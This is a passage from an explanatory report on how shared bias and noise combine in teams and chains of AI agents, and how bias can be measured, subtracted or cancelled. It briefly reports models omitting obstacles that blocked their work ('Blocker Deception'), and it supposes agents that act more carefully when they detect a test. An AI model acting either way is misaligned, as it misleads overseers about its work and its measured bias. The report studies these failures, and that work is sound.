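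Debate made agents agree much more but improved their accuracy only slightly. In teams of five that revised their answers twice, the typical spread of answers fell by 93%, from 0.211 to 0.014 orders of magnitude, while the variance of the task-specific bias changed by a median of less than 1%. The final average was 2.1% more accurate than a single agent, but required fifteen answers instead of one. Averaging the five first answers had already improved accuracy by 1.3%.

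Agents that saw only their own previous answer improved at least as much as agents that read their peers' answers, but their answers diverged instead of converging. Here too, the small gain from debate probably came from the extra attempts rather than the exchange. In 22.5% of the teams, a software fault showed agents some wrong versions of their peers' answers, but excluding those teams barely changed the results for teams of copies.

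### Attempts to change the repeated error

Changing the agents might remove the bias if averaging and debate can't. Fortuna and Bertalanič looked for changes that both improved the team's answers and reduced the variance of the task-specific bias. They did not accept a lower correlation between agents as proof of success, because adding noise to every agent would also lower it.

| Change | Effect on the team's error | Variance of task-specific bias |
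|---|---|---|
| Five different models of similar accuracy | 6.6% lower than the average of their own teams | Not reported |
| Sampling temperature raised from 0.4 to 1.0 | No detectable change | 4% lower |
| A different solution template for each agent | 4.6% lower, but not reliably | 10% lower |
| Software does the multiplication | 0.54 orders of magnitude higher | No clear reading |
| Opposite steering of pairs of agents | No detectable change | 1% higher |
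| One layer of the network skipped | About 11% lower, in one model | 9 to 11% lower |
| Correction fitted to known answers | 4.3% below a single agent, against 1.5% uncorrected | 0.5% higher |

Mixing models worked better than adding copies of one model, because different models' errors were less correlated than those of copies. A team of the five similarly accurate models did better than the average team of copies of one of them, but no better than the team of copies of the best one. Fortuna and Bertalanič scored all 4,928 possible mixtures of two to five models, and none was reliably better than a team of only gpt-oss-20b, the most accurate model. The members' accuracy predicted a mixture's error almost perfectly, while the correlation between their errors predicted hardly any of it. On these problems, a principal who knows which model is best would do better to use only that model, although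 finding out which is best takes questions with known answers.

A model's temperature setting controls how randomly it chooses words. Raising it to 1.0 made the answers more than four times as spread out but changed the error of teams of ten by no more than about 1%. Averaging cancelled most of the extra noise but left the bias.

Changes to the prompts gave mixed results. Giving each agent a different template for breaking a problem into parts improved the team's answers, but the gain was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing six changes. Having the model list the factors of a calculation and software multiply them made the answers much worse, and the share that missed by more than a factor of a hundred rose from 51.5% to 66.9%. Fortuna and Bertalanič conclude that the models were choosing the wrong factors, and that multiplying several wrong factors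 can produce a larger error than a single wrong guess. Adding a list of reference values made the answers worse still, while specifying the units had no clear effect. The test that gave each agent a different anchor was inconclusive because the researchers couldn't separate the anchor's effect from that of the model receiving it.

They also altered the internal activity of one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 150 of the questions. Steering pairs of agents towards opposite strategies, such as starting from the whole or from the parts, did not improve the team's performance, and adding random noise made it worse. Skipping one of the model's 28 layers improved it, even though every agent received the same change and the team was no more diverse than before. This result comes from a single model and needs further testing, but it suggests that changing a bias can help more than varying the agents.

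For the last test in the table, the researchers fitted a straight line from the models' estimates to the true answers on 90% of the questions, then used it to correct the estimates on the other 10%. This removed the overall bias but not the task-specific bias. If a model estimates one million on two questions, the line applies the same correction to both, even if the true answers are 100,000 and ten million.

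### Why both findings can be true

In both studies, pooling copies of a model removed noise and left bias in place. The studies differ only in how much noise they found, and they measured it under very different conditions.

| | Hägele and colleagues | Fortuna and Bertalanič |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Multiple choice, coding, safety questions | Numerical estimates |
| Models | Leading reasoning models of mid-2025, and Qwen3 | 15 open-weight models, 11 of them below 15 billion parameters |
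| Reasoning | Long, with many actions in the coding tasks | Thinking modes off, at most 1,024 tokens |
| What changed between runs | Random choices and, in multiple choice, the worked examples in the prompt | Mainly random choices, at a low temperature |
| Main measure | Noise as a share of all error | Task-specific bias as a share of the variance |

The length of the reasoning may matter most. Hägele and colleagues found that the noise share was lowest where models reasoned least, and the estimation models had little room to reason. One prompt even asked for the answer before the reasoning. A low noise share here fits that trend. But Fortuna and Bertalanič did not test longer reasoning, so nobody knows whether it would make these errors less repetitive or just smaller.

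The result also depends on what varies between runs. In the multiple-choice experiments, each run used a different random set of worked examples, so the examples' influence counted as noise. The effect of wording likewise counted as noise when the delivery readings came from two versions of the instruction. The estimation study mostly kept the prompt fixed and used a temperature that limits randomness, both of which reduce the measured noise.

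The tasks differ in how large a repeated error can become. A model that doesn't know how many litres of water a city uses can be wrong by a factor of a thousand in every answer, while the error on a four-option question is limited because each answer is simply right or wrong. Finally, the main finding of Hägele and colleagues is a trend. The noise share can rise with every extra step of reasoning and still be less than half of the error.

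These differences greatly affect how much redundancy helps. Averaging the answers of nine agents with unrelated noise would reduce the mean squared error by 71% if noise made up 80% of it, but by only 8% if noise made up 9.4%. A developer can't assume that the share of noise found in a published study applies to a different task.

### Frontier models in late 2026

Both studies used models that are weaker than the best systems of late 2026. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 newer models on 544 short prompts that most people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The prompts came in families of four, an original and three close variants, and each model answered every prompt six times.

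The five best models were right on 96 to 98% of single tries, but they averaged 86% on a stricter score that required sixteen correct answers in a row, four to each prompt in a family. Across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from prompts that a model got wrong on all six tries, and the other half came from prompts that it got wrong only some of the time.

The errors of the best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, were mostly bias, although a low consistency score might suggest mostly noise. The model was right on 97.8% of single tries. If its errors had been random, it would have answered sixteen times in a row without a mistake only 70% of the time. If it had always failed on the same 2.2% of prompts, scattered at random across the families of prompts, it would have made no mistakes in 91% of families. It actually made none in 92.4%.

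The published scores also show how often an error repeats. Dividing the chance of four wrong answers in a row by the chance of one wrong answer gives the chance that three further tries fail after a first failure:

| Model | One try wrong | Four tries wrong | Three more failures after the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 2.2% | 2.1% | 95% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 6.6% | 4.7% | 71% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 3.2% | 2.1% | 66% |
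| GPT-6.2 Sol | 2.7% | 1.6% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 31.3% | 16.4% | 52% |

The last column is above 50% for all 18 models. Since the noise share on right-or-wrong questions is the chance that a second try succeeds after a first failure, noise made up less than half of the squared error in every model. The noise share for GPT-6.2 Astra was about 5%, so pooling answers from copies of that model would gain almost nothing on these prompts.

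More reasoning had already removed most of GPT-6.2 Astra's noise. The model was wrong on 5.1% of single tries at its lowest reasoning setting and 2.2% at its highest, while the chance of four wrong answers in a row was 2.1% at both. Like redundancy, the extra reasoning reduced the errors that varied between tries and left the ones that repeated. Hägele and colleagues also found that larger reasoning budgets tend to lower the noise share. But in Claude Sonnet 5.5, more reasoning reduced both kinds of error by about the same proportion.

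Kelly and colleagues chose prompts that at least one earlier model had failed, so their error rates don't apply to everyday requests. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so an agent that handles only text may have a different mix of bias and noise.

Many repeated errors were specific to one version of a task. Among the twelve best models, 61 to 85% of the families with any wrong answer had errors on only one of their four prompts. Giving each agent a different wording might therefore turn some of a pipeline's bias into noise, which voting could then average out. The experiment doesn't prove this, because the variants also changed names, layouts and sometimes the right answer. Different models also tended to fail on the same version. In one family, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same prompt.

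Scoring answers as right or wrong shows whether an error repeats but not its direction. OpenAI found errors with a clear direction in its own tests. According to *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), the two models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses this under "Blocker Deception". These omissions all make the work look more complete than it is, so they don't offset one another as high and low estimates do.

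Whether redundancy helps with omissions depends on how the pipeline combines the reports. Suppose each of nine subagents independently leaves out a missing file 70% of the time. A managing agent that keeps only what most reports mention would leave it out 90% of the time, while one that passes on every obstacle in any report would include it 96% of the time. If all nine subagents always left it out, neither method would work. OpenAI addressed the bias directly by adding instructions to Codex, its coding agent, which substantially reduced the omissions.

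### Test questions and a principal's intent

None of these studies measures how well an agent understands a principal's intent over many handovers. Most of their tasks have a definite right answer, and the model gets each task directly from the researchers, not through a chain of briefs. A model that misjudges how much coffee people drank at a conference usually understands the question but lacks the facts to answer it, whereas an agent that reads "without hurting service" as permission for a 14% cut may have all the facts and still misunderstand what the principal meant.

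Hägele and colleagues came closest to this problem when they removed the answer options from the safety questions. They found that a model's answers varied more as its reasoning grew longer, but they had no target against which to measure bias. They also distinguish bias that arises when a model misses its training objective from bias that arises when the objective differs from what its designers intended. They believe the second kind was negligible in their tasks, but worry that it could come to dominate the error as models improve and the other sources shrink. A managing agent's brief can similarly differ from what the principal intended.

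One pattern in the results of Kelly and colleagues does resemble a misread instruction. In 8% of the wrong answers, the model accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a puzzle, overlooking a detail the researchers had changed. The brief that replaced a new book with a famous song of the same name contained this kind of mistake.

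## Can a shared bias be measured and subtracted?

An error that repeats is predictable, so anyone who knows its size can remove it. If a group of agents' answers to instructions like the delivery one are 4 points too high on average, the principal can subtract 4 points from every answer. But the principal can't work out the size of the error from the agents' answers alone.

### Why disagreement can't reveal a shared bias

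Disagreement among agents reflects noise and any biases that differ between them, but a shared bias has no effect on it. Suppose three agents read the delivery instruction as 12%, 14% and 16%. If their shared bias were 5 points larger, they would read it as 17%, 19% and 21%, and the gaps between them would be the same. Pipelines often treat disagreement as a warning and agreement as reassurance, but agreement doesn't show that the shared bias is small.

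The proof by Afrin and Shihab that judges' scores can't expose a common error rests on the same kind of shift. Write each judge's score as the true quality q plus an error eⱼ, and let h be any amount, which may differ from one answer to the next. Then:

score = q + eⱼ = (q + h) + (eⱼ − h)

The same scores fit a true quality of q with errors eⱼ, or a true quality of q + h with errors eⱼ − h. No analysis of the scores can show which is correct without an outside reference, such as a set of known answers, or a further assumption.

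References can be wrong too. If the principal's recorded answers vary from day to day, the variation shifts every agent's measured error at once and looks like an error the agents share. Afrin and Shihab show that using two references with unrelated errors can separate this variation from the agents' real shared error. They recommend references of different kinds, such as an exact check and a judge from outside the group.

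### What contradictions can reveal

Logic can supply a further assumption, that exactly one of two opposite claims is true. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, used pairs of such claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is greater than 72. If two models both accept both claims in a pair, they have accepted the same false claim, whichever one it is. The share of pairs on which this happens is a minimum for the models' shared error, and it can be counted without knowing which claims are true.

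In Gorbett and colleagues' worked example, two models judge 100 pairs of claims, and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both models also accept the true claim, which contradicts the false one. The shared error is 10%, but the contradictions prove only that it is at least 6%. In the other 4, both models accept the false claim and reject the true one. Gorbett and colleagues call this a flip, and a shared flip looks the same as two models agreeing on the truth.

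They also prove that no higher minimum is possible without known answers or more assumptions. The same verdicts would have been correct if the other claim in the pair had been true.

A consistent misreading of an instruction produces flips. Copies that always read the delivery instruction as 14% would accept the claim that the cut may exceed 12% and reject the claim that it may not. Their answers would never contradict each other, so the guaranteed minimum would be zero.

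Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from five families. When they took the models' yes-or-no answers at face value, contradictions accounted for 71 to 98% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset. Much of this came from a tendency to say yes to everything, and after they adjusted for it, the range was 30 to 78%. They also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a verdict from a model's internal activity. For probes trained on both claims of each pair, the range was 5 to 77%. The check is weakest for consistent agents, which are the ones a principal is most inclined to trust.

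The same experiments tested whether models from different families share fewer errors. If two models wrongly accept fractions p₁ and p₂ of the false claims, and their errors have a correlation of ρ, the fraction that both accept is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

With error rates of 10% and a correlation of 0.36, two models share 4.2% of the false claims. A considerable gain in independence, lowering the correlation to 0.26, would reduce this to 3.3%, but so would a modest gain in accuracy, lowering both error rates to 8%.

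With one type of probe, the average error correlation was 0.36 for pairs of models from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false claims on which both models erred fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, while shared errors rose from 8.4% to 8.9%, a difference small enough to be chance. Two families each had only one model, a less accurate one, which could appear only in cross-family pairs. Without those models, the shared-error rate in the second comparison was 8.4% both within and across families. Rates for individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, so a principal learns more by measuring a particular pair than by checking whether its models come from different companies.

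Contradictions can also expose one kind of bias in numerical answers. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) asked 16 models for the probability that something would go well, such as a student passing an exam, and separately for the probability that it wouldn't. The two should add up to 100%. For 14 models, the total was too high by an average of 4 to 17 points. For Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, it was too low by 5 and 8 points, respectively.

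When a model's probabilities for success and failure add up to more than 100%, Cho and Koshiyama interpret this as optimism, but the sum is the same whichever outcome is the good one. A high sum shows that the model gives high probabilities to whatever the question mentions, rather than to success in particular. A model that gave every even bet a 90% chance of success and a 10% chance of failure would be very optimistic, but its answers would add up to 100%.

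### Subtracting a bias measured on reference cases

Reference cases can reveal a consistent bias as well. Suppose the principal has recorded the intended answers to m instructions of the same kind as the delivery one, and the group of agents reads them all. Write the group's error on case i as b + uᵢ, where b is the overall bias and uᵢ is the part that varies between cases and averages zero. The variance of uᵢ is v, which includes task-specific bias and whatever noise survives averaging. The average error on the reference cases estimates the bias:

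estimated bias = b + (u₁ + u₂ + … + u_m)/m

If the cases are unrelated, the last term has a variance of v/m. Subtracting the estimate from the group's answer to a new task removes b but introduces this estimation error. The bias term in the mean squared error changes from b² to v/m, so subtraction pays when:

b² > v/m, or equivalently m > v/b²

With a bias b of 4 points and a variance v of 100, v/b² is 6.25, so subtracting the estimated bias reduces the expected squared error if the estimate uses at least seven cases. With 25 cases, the bias term falls from 16 to 4.

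The variance of 100 remains. The mean squared error on a new task falls from 116 to 104, and the typical miss from 10.8 points to 10.2. The correction removes three-quarters of the bias term but only about a tenth of the mean squared error. It helps more when a principal adds up many results, because overall bias accumulates in the sum while the other errors partly cancel. For the sum of 100 answers, the same correction reduces the mean squared error from 170,000 to 50,000.

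New reference cases are more useful than repeated runs of old ones. If task-specific bias accounts for 96% of the variance and leftover noise for 4%, rerunning old cases can remove only the 4%, while each new case helps average out both.

When cases are few, subtracting part of the estimate is better than subtracting all of it. If the principal subtracts a fraction c, the bias term becomes:

(1 − c)²b² + c²v/m

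The first part is the bias left in place, and the second is the estimation error that the correction brings in. The sum is smallest when c = b²/(b² + v/m). For b = 4 and v = 100:

| Reference cases | Bias term, nothing subtracted | Bias term, full estimate subtracted | Best fraction to subtract | Bias term, best fraction subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16 | 50 | 24% | 12.1 |
| 5 | 16 | 20 | 44% | 8.9 |
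| 7 | 16 | 14.3 | 53% | 7.5 |
| 25 | 16 | 4 | 80% | 3.2 |
| 100 | 16 | 1 | 94% | 0.9 |

With five cases, subtracting the full estimate does more harm than good, while subtracting 44% of it nearly halves the bias term. The best fraction depends on the true bias, which the principal doesn't know, so in practice the principal has to rely on experience with similar agents or make a cautious guess. Subtracting half of the estimate helps with three or more cases.

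In a chain of handovers, the best place to measure bias is at the end. Suppose each of ten handovers adds a bias of 4 points and an independent random error with a variance of 100. Without a correction, the bias term is 40², or 1,600. If the principal measures the bias of a single handover on 25 cases and subtracts that estimate at every step, the same estimation error is repeated ten times, which leaves a bias term of 10² × 4 = 400. If the principal instead runs the whole chain on 25 reference cases and subtracts the average final error, the bias term is 1,000/25 = 40. Measuring the whole chain takes ten times as many agent runs but the same number of known answers.

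### Correcting five countries with data from seven others

Zerhoudi (2026), in *Wrong Together*, tried subtracting the shared bias of language models that stood in for survey respondents. Six models from four families answered 60 questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Global Attitudes surveys, each time in the role of a randomly chosen person from one of 12 countries. Zerhoudi compared the share of simulated people who chose each option with the share of real people who did.

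The six models made many of the same mistakes. All six shared 58% of the variance in their errors, and 65% of this shared part was the same in every country. Extra runs would have helped little, since random variation between runs made up at most 9% of any model's mean squared error in a related analysis of questions with ordered answers.

For each option of each question, Zerhoudi calculated the models' average error in seven of the countries and subtracted it from their estimates for the other five. This reduced the average error in those five countries from 19.4 percentage points to 12.9. When Zerhoudi shuffled the corrections between questions with the same number of options as a control, the median error was 24.6 points. Every shuffled correction did worse than the genuine one, and most did worse than no correction.

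The correction also helped more when the bias was more stable across countries. Zerhoudi divided the questions into three groups by the share of the error that was the same in all seven countries. In the least stable group, that share averaged 26%, and the correction reduced the error in the other five countries by 0.019. In the most stable group, the share averaged 86%, and the correction reduced the error by 0.123.

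The corrections removed task-specific bias as well as overall bias, because the same questions came up in all 12 countries. The equivalent in delegation is an instruction that many principals send. If seven departments have explained what they meant by "without hurting service", the agents' average error on those seven can be used to correct their readings of the phrase for five more. This doesn't work for an instruction that arrives only once.

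Subtracting the same amount from all six models' estimates necessarily left their disagreement unchanged, and disagreement was no better at identifying bad estimates afterwards. All the survey results already existed when Zerhoudi designed the experiment, so the experiment doesn't show how well corrected estimates would predict a new survey.

### Comparing two cases

A constant bias can cancel even if nobody has measured it. If the agents' readings of two instructions, A and B, are both too high by b, then apart from noise:

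(T_A + b) − (T_B + b) = T_A − T_B

In Zerhoudi's data, the average error was 0.199 for a single country's figure and 0.166 for the difference between two countries. Cancelling the constant part of the error also made disagreement between models a better warning of a bad estimate. When Zerhoudi paired an estimate that was clearly off by more than ten points with one that was not, the models disagreed more about the bad one in 87% of pairs for differences between countries, but in only 71% for single countries. Sending the most disputed fifth of the comparisons to human researchers reduced the share of bad estimates among the rest from 63.7% to 54.8%, counting only those that could be classified as bad or not from the data. More than half were still bad, partly because the models also share errors that vary from country to country.

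Subtracting one reading from another adds their noise variances. If a single agent reads each of two instructions like the delivery one, with a noise variance of 36, the difference has a variance of 72, which is more than the mean squared error of 52 for either reading alone. With averages of nine agents, the variance of the difference is 8, compared with a mean squared error of 20 for one average. Subtraction removes the shared bias, but it works best on averages because they have less noise.

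A principal who knows one of the two targets can use the comparison to estimate the other. Suppose the agents read this year's instruction as 14% and last year's as 11%, and last year the principal meant 7%. Adding the 3-point difference to 7% gives an estimate of 10% for what the principal wants this year. This is the same as subtracting a bias measured on a single reference case. The table suggests that one case is far too few, but the method works well if the two instructions are so alike that the agents make the same task-specific error on both.

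The same cancellation helps when judges choose between drafts. Afrin and Shihab point out that a scoring error common to every draft for a prompt can't change which draft wins. A preference for long drafts doesn't cancel, because it raises the scores of only some drafts.

### Corrections for yes-or-no answers and averages

When agents answer yes or no, their bias consists of two error rates. Doctors have the same problem with screening tests, and Rogan and Gladen published the standard correction in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). Suppose a judge model checks whether briefs match the principal's intent. Its sensitivity, q₁, is the share of good briefs that it accepts, and its specificity, q₀, is the share of bad briefs that it rejects. If a fraction θ of the briefs are good, the judge accepts a fraction:

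p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Solving for θ gives the Rogan–Gladen estimate:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1)/(q₀ + q₁ − 1)

For example, a judge that accepts 90% of good briefs and rejects 70% of bad ones might accept 78% of a large batch. The corrected share of good briefs is (0.78 + 0.70 − 1)/(0.70 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.48/0.60, or 80%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) and *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) apply this formula to language models.

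The formula corrects the total but not the individual verdicts. In the example, 8% of the accepted briefs are bad and 36% of the rejected ones are good, but the calculation doesn't identify which ones. Mistakes can also offset one another in the total. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), a judge gave 8 wrong yes verdicts and 16 wrong no verdicts, but these 24 mistakes changed the overall rate by only 4 percentage points.

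The denominator, q₀ + q₁ − 1, measures how much better the judge is than chance. When it is 0.6, the formula multiplies any error in p by 1.7, and when it is 0.1, by 10. The estimate can even be negative, as it was for three of four rates in the same study when the judge's specificity was estimated from only three known cases. The formula also can't recover information that the judge never provided. In *Catching One in Five* (2026), a judge found no defects in a batch of customer conversations where human reviewers confirmed 23, and the corrected count was still no higher than zero.

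Correcting judgments of one agent's work with error rates measured on another's can increase the error. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had two judge models grade answers to biology questions from two other models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma was actually ahead by 4.8 percentage points, but the two judges' uncorrected judgments put it behind by 12.7 and 11.5 points. A Rogan–Gladen correction that used the same error rates for both models put it behind by 33.0 and 21.8 points. The judges were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for Qwen than for Gemma, so their bias did not cancel in the comparison and a common correction could not remove it.

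Prediction-powered inference is a related method that also works for numbers. It starts from the known answers and uses the agents' readings to adjust them:

estimate = (average known answer on reference cases) + λ × (average reading on new cases − average reading on reference cases)

With λ = 1, this is equivalent to the subtraction rule. Suppose the principal wanted an average cut of 10% on the reference cases, but the agents read those cases as 14% on average and a thousand new instructions as 15% on average. The estimated average for the new instructions is 10 + (15 − 14) = 11%. A smaller λ relies less on the agents, and the best value approaches zero as their readings become less informative. In Fiedler's biology test, this method correctly put Gemma ahead, but by about 14 or 15 points instead of 4.8. It did better than the shared correction mainly because it used separate reference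 cases for each model.

*This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026), a paper on simulated research participants, asks whether researchers still need the model once they have collected enough human data to estimate its bias. They may not need it to estimate an average over many cases, because the human data already provides an estimate. In delegation, the agents are still needed because each new instruction must be interpreted, and the principal's answers to 25 old ones don't supply that interpretation.

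### When a measured bias no longer applies

A correction assumes that the bias on new tasks is the same as on the reference cases. Bias that varies from task to task breaks this assumption even if nothing else changes. This is why a fitted correction removed the overall bias on the Fermi problems but left most of the error.

Updates to a model can also change its bias. Suppose a principal subtracts 4 points, and a new version of the model then reads instructions 2 points too low. The correction changes the error from −2 to −6 and makes the squared error nine times as large. Subtracting 4 points helps only while the true bias is above 2.

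Biases do differ this much between related models and tasks. In Cho and Koshiyama's experiments, the sum of Claude Haiku 4.5's probabilities was 6 points too high, while the sums for its larger relatives were too low. Changing the question mattered more. When the models rated how significant the opportunities and risks in a scenario were, the sums were 16 to 42 points too high. When they rated how strongly they would recommend acting or not acting, the sums for six of seven models were 13 to 69 points too low. *RBCorr* (2026), which corrects models' preferences for particular answer options, likewise found that its correction values were specific to the model, dataset and prompt format.

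The measurement can also mislead if agents behave differently when they detect a test. An agent that recognized the reference cases might take more care and overshoot by 1 point on them, then overshoot by 4 in ordinary work. Subtracting 1 would leave a bias of 3 points, but the principal would believe the bias was gone. Taking reference cases from real past work and mixing them with current tasks makes them harder to recognize, though it can't rule out the problem.

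### Telling agents to correct a known leaning

Many misreadings aren't numerical, so subtraction can't correct them. For example, agents may take "the customer" to mean the shop when the principal means the shopper. The principal can instead tell the agents about the bias and ask them to correct for it.

Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *The Judge Can Debias Itself* that warning a model about a bias can work well. In one test, three models chose between a correct answer and a wrong one that cited invented authorities, such as a nonexistent MIT study. A warning about this bias raised Claude Opus 4.6's accuracy from 78.8% to 90.6% and Gemma 4 26B's from 51.0% to 74.8%. Across all three models and seven kinds of bias, warnings improved 13 of the 21 results and worsened 7, by at most two percentage points each.

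Yin and colleagues also had the models review their own verdicts, and the review helped more when it targeted a specific bias. With fake citations, a review for "any systematic bias" raised the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.6 to 80.8%, while a review for this particular bias raised it to 84.4%.

Part of this experiment could not have detected overcorrection. In the tests with fake citations, confident language and polished formatting, the wrong answer always had the misleading feature and the correct one never did. A judge that rejected every answer with a citation would have scored 100% on the citation tests, though it would be useless for real work, where good answers also cite sources.

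Other experiments found that instructions do too little to correct bias. When Cho and Koshiyama warned GPT-5.4 about optimism, its average estimate fell from 49.5% to 46.0%. That 3.5-point drop was about a third of the 10 points by which its probabilities added up to more than 100%. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), models told to be "neutral and unbiased" still strongly favored themselves. More detailed instructions can even make answers worse. *Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) tested models on questions that people tend to answer irrationally. Telling a model to act as a rational investor helped modestly, but adding the key findings of the research on these biases reduced rational answers by about 29%.

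Instructions meant to reduce a bias can also overcorrect. *Evaluating Sycophancy in Chinese Large Language Models on Factual Questions* (2026) found that telling models not to agree with a user's mistaken belief often reduced wrong answers, by up to 6.5 percentage points. But when DeepSeek and Doubao answered without reasoning first, the instruction also turned 21.8% and 20.9% of their correct answers into expressions of uncertainty. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) similarly found that methods that made models resist baseless objections often made them ignore good evidence as well.

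In *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models*, Christian and Mazor (2026) measured overcorrection most directly, because they had a target for every case, which was the model's own answer when the prompt mentioned neither race nor gender. They gave 65 yes-or-no decisions about people, such as whether to approve a loan, to GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B, varying the person's race and gender. They measured distance from the target in log-odds, where one unit multiplies the odds of a yes by about 2.7.

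| Instruction | GPT-4.1, average distance from its blind answer | Qwen2.5-7B, average distance from its blind answer |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.85 | 1.34 |
| Do not discriminate | 4.85 | 2.48 |
| Ignore race and gender | 4.64 | 2.49 |
| Answer as if you did not know | 9.24 | 5.46 |

The instructions reduced some of the average differences between groups but moved individual answers further from the target. In a scholarship decision, GPT-4.1 originally favored men by 0.67 units. When told to answer as if it didn't know the applicant's gender, it favored women by 1.95 units.

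Removing the information worked. Christian and Mazor let each model send a fresh copy of itself a version of the case without race or gender, then use the copy's answer. A pipeline's designer can do the same when they know which detail misleads the agents, although the fresh copy keeps every bias that doesn't depend on that detail.

Developers can also train a bias out of a model if they have enough correct answers. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning*, trained Qwen3-32B on about 30,000 examples with mathematically optimal forecasts. Its strong tendency to overreact to recent data became statistically indistinguishable from zero on new data. But training can also overcorrect. *One Bias After Another* (2026) examined reward models, which score answers during the training of other models. Developers had trained several of them not to favor long answers, and these tended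 to prefer short wrong answers to correct ones.

Instructing an agent to correct for a bias has an effect of unknown size, unlike subtracting a measured amount. The instructed agent has a different bias, which must be measured on its own reference cases. These should include cases where the original bias gave the right answer, because overcorrection shows up only there. For example, if agents tend to read "the customer" as the shop, the test set needs instructions in which the principal does mean the shop.

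Telling agents the missing fact is more reliable than describing their bias to them. Cho and Koshiyama included control questions that stated the relevant probability, and every model reported it without bias. A principal who notices that agents keep choosing 14% can write "up to 10%" in the instruction.

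## Do deliberately different interpreters cancel each other's bias?

Measuring a bias requires known answers, which a principal may not have. A pipeline can instead combine agents that interpret instructions differently, in the hope that one agent's tendency to cut too much will offset another's to cut too little. This works only if the agents' biases point in different directions, and agents that look different often make the same mistakes.

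### The bias of a mixed group

Suppose agent i has a bias of bᵢ and noise of eᵢ on a task, so that its reading is T + bᵢ + eᵢ. The average of N such readings misses the target by:

error of the average = (b₁ + … + b_N)/N + (e₁ + … + e_N)/N

Each agent's bias is the same on every run, so a mixed group's bias is the average of its members' biases. Three agents with biases of +6, +4 and +2 points have a group bias of +4. If the second agent's bias were −2 instead, the group bias would be +2.

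Squared biases split in the same way as squared errors:

average of the members' squared biases = (group bias)² + variance of the members' biases

For the first group this is 18.7 = 16 + 2.7, and for the second it is 14.7 = 4 + 10.7. Averaging removes the last term, so it helps most when the members' biases are widely scattered. But the gain is relative to the average member. In the first group, the agent with a bias of +2 is closer to the target than the group's average is, and the second group's average is only as close as its best members. A principal who knew which agent was best would do at least as well with three copies of it.

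Principals rarely know that, so it is useful to treat the agents as random draws from all those available. Give each one a bias of B + dᵢ, where B is common to the whole population and dᵢ varies between agents with a variance of t². If the noise is unrelated, the expected mean squared errors are:

N different agents: B² + (t² + s²)/N

N copies of one randomly chosen agent: B² + t² + s²/N

With a noise variance s² of 36, nine agents give these results:

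| Common bias B | Spread of biases t | Nine copies of one agent | Nine different agents | Limit for very many different agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 16 |
| 4 | 3 | 29 | 21 | 16 |
| 1 | 5 | 30 | 7.8 | 1 |

Using different agents removes the spread but leaves B², no matter how many agents are added. If all the available models learned from business writing full of ambitious targets, they will tend to read "cut costs" as a deep cut, and most of their bias will be in B.

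### Other models, other prompts, other information

The most common way to vary the interpreters is to use models from different companies. This helps to the extent that differences in training data and methods give the models different biases.

An easier way to make interpreters differ is to give copies of one model different prompts or roles. This varies the effect of the wording but not the biases that the model has under every prompt. Li and colleagues found that giving agents different professions did not stop their preferences from becoming more lopsided along a chain. Kohli found that the effective number of judges in a panel of nine models stayed between about 2.0 and 2.5 across three versions of the prompt and two temperature settings. But the whole panel got the same version each time, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if every judge had a different prompt.

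Giving agents different information can correct errors that neither of these changes would. An agent that has read the principal's earlier messages about deliveries may know that 10% was the intended cut, while an agent that sees only the brief has to guess, whichever model it uses. There were clear cases of this in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026), which gave 305 multiple-choice questions to 15 models without internet access. Two of the hardest questions depended on a 2014 resolution that the prompts didn't include, and adding another model would not have supplied it. Only one model answered one of these questions correctly, and none answered the other.

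### Pairing opposite leanings

A designer can also choose agents because their biases are opposed. The cleanest example comes from judge models, which often favor whichever of two drafts they see first. Let D be how much better draft A is than draft B, p the advantage of coming first, and v the advantage that A gets from being longer. The judge's preference for A is then:

A shown first: D + p + v

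B shown first: D − p + v

Average of the two: D + v

Swapping the order of the answers cancels the judge's bias toward the first one, but not its bias toward longer answers, as Arbuzov also notes. Suppose answer B is better by 1 point, coming first adds 3 points, and A's extra length adds 2. The judge scores A 4 points higher when A comes first, and B 2 points higher when B comes first. On average, it wrongly scores A 1 point higher. Without the length bias, it would correctly score B 1 point higher.

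This works without measuring p, because the swap reverses its sign and leaves its size unchanged. If coming first added 3 points to A's score but only 2 to B's, half a point of bias would remain. Cancelling the preference for length the same way would require a second pair of drafts with the same quality and the lengths reversed.

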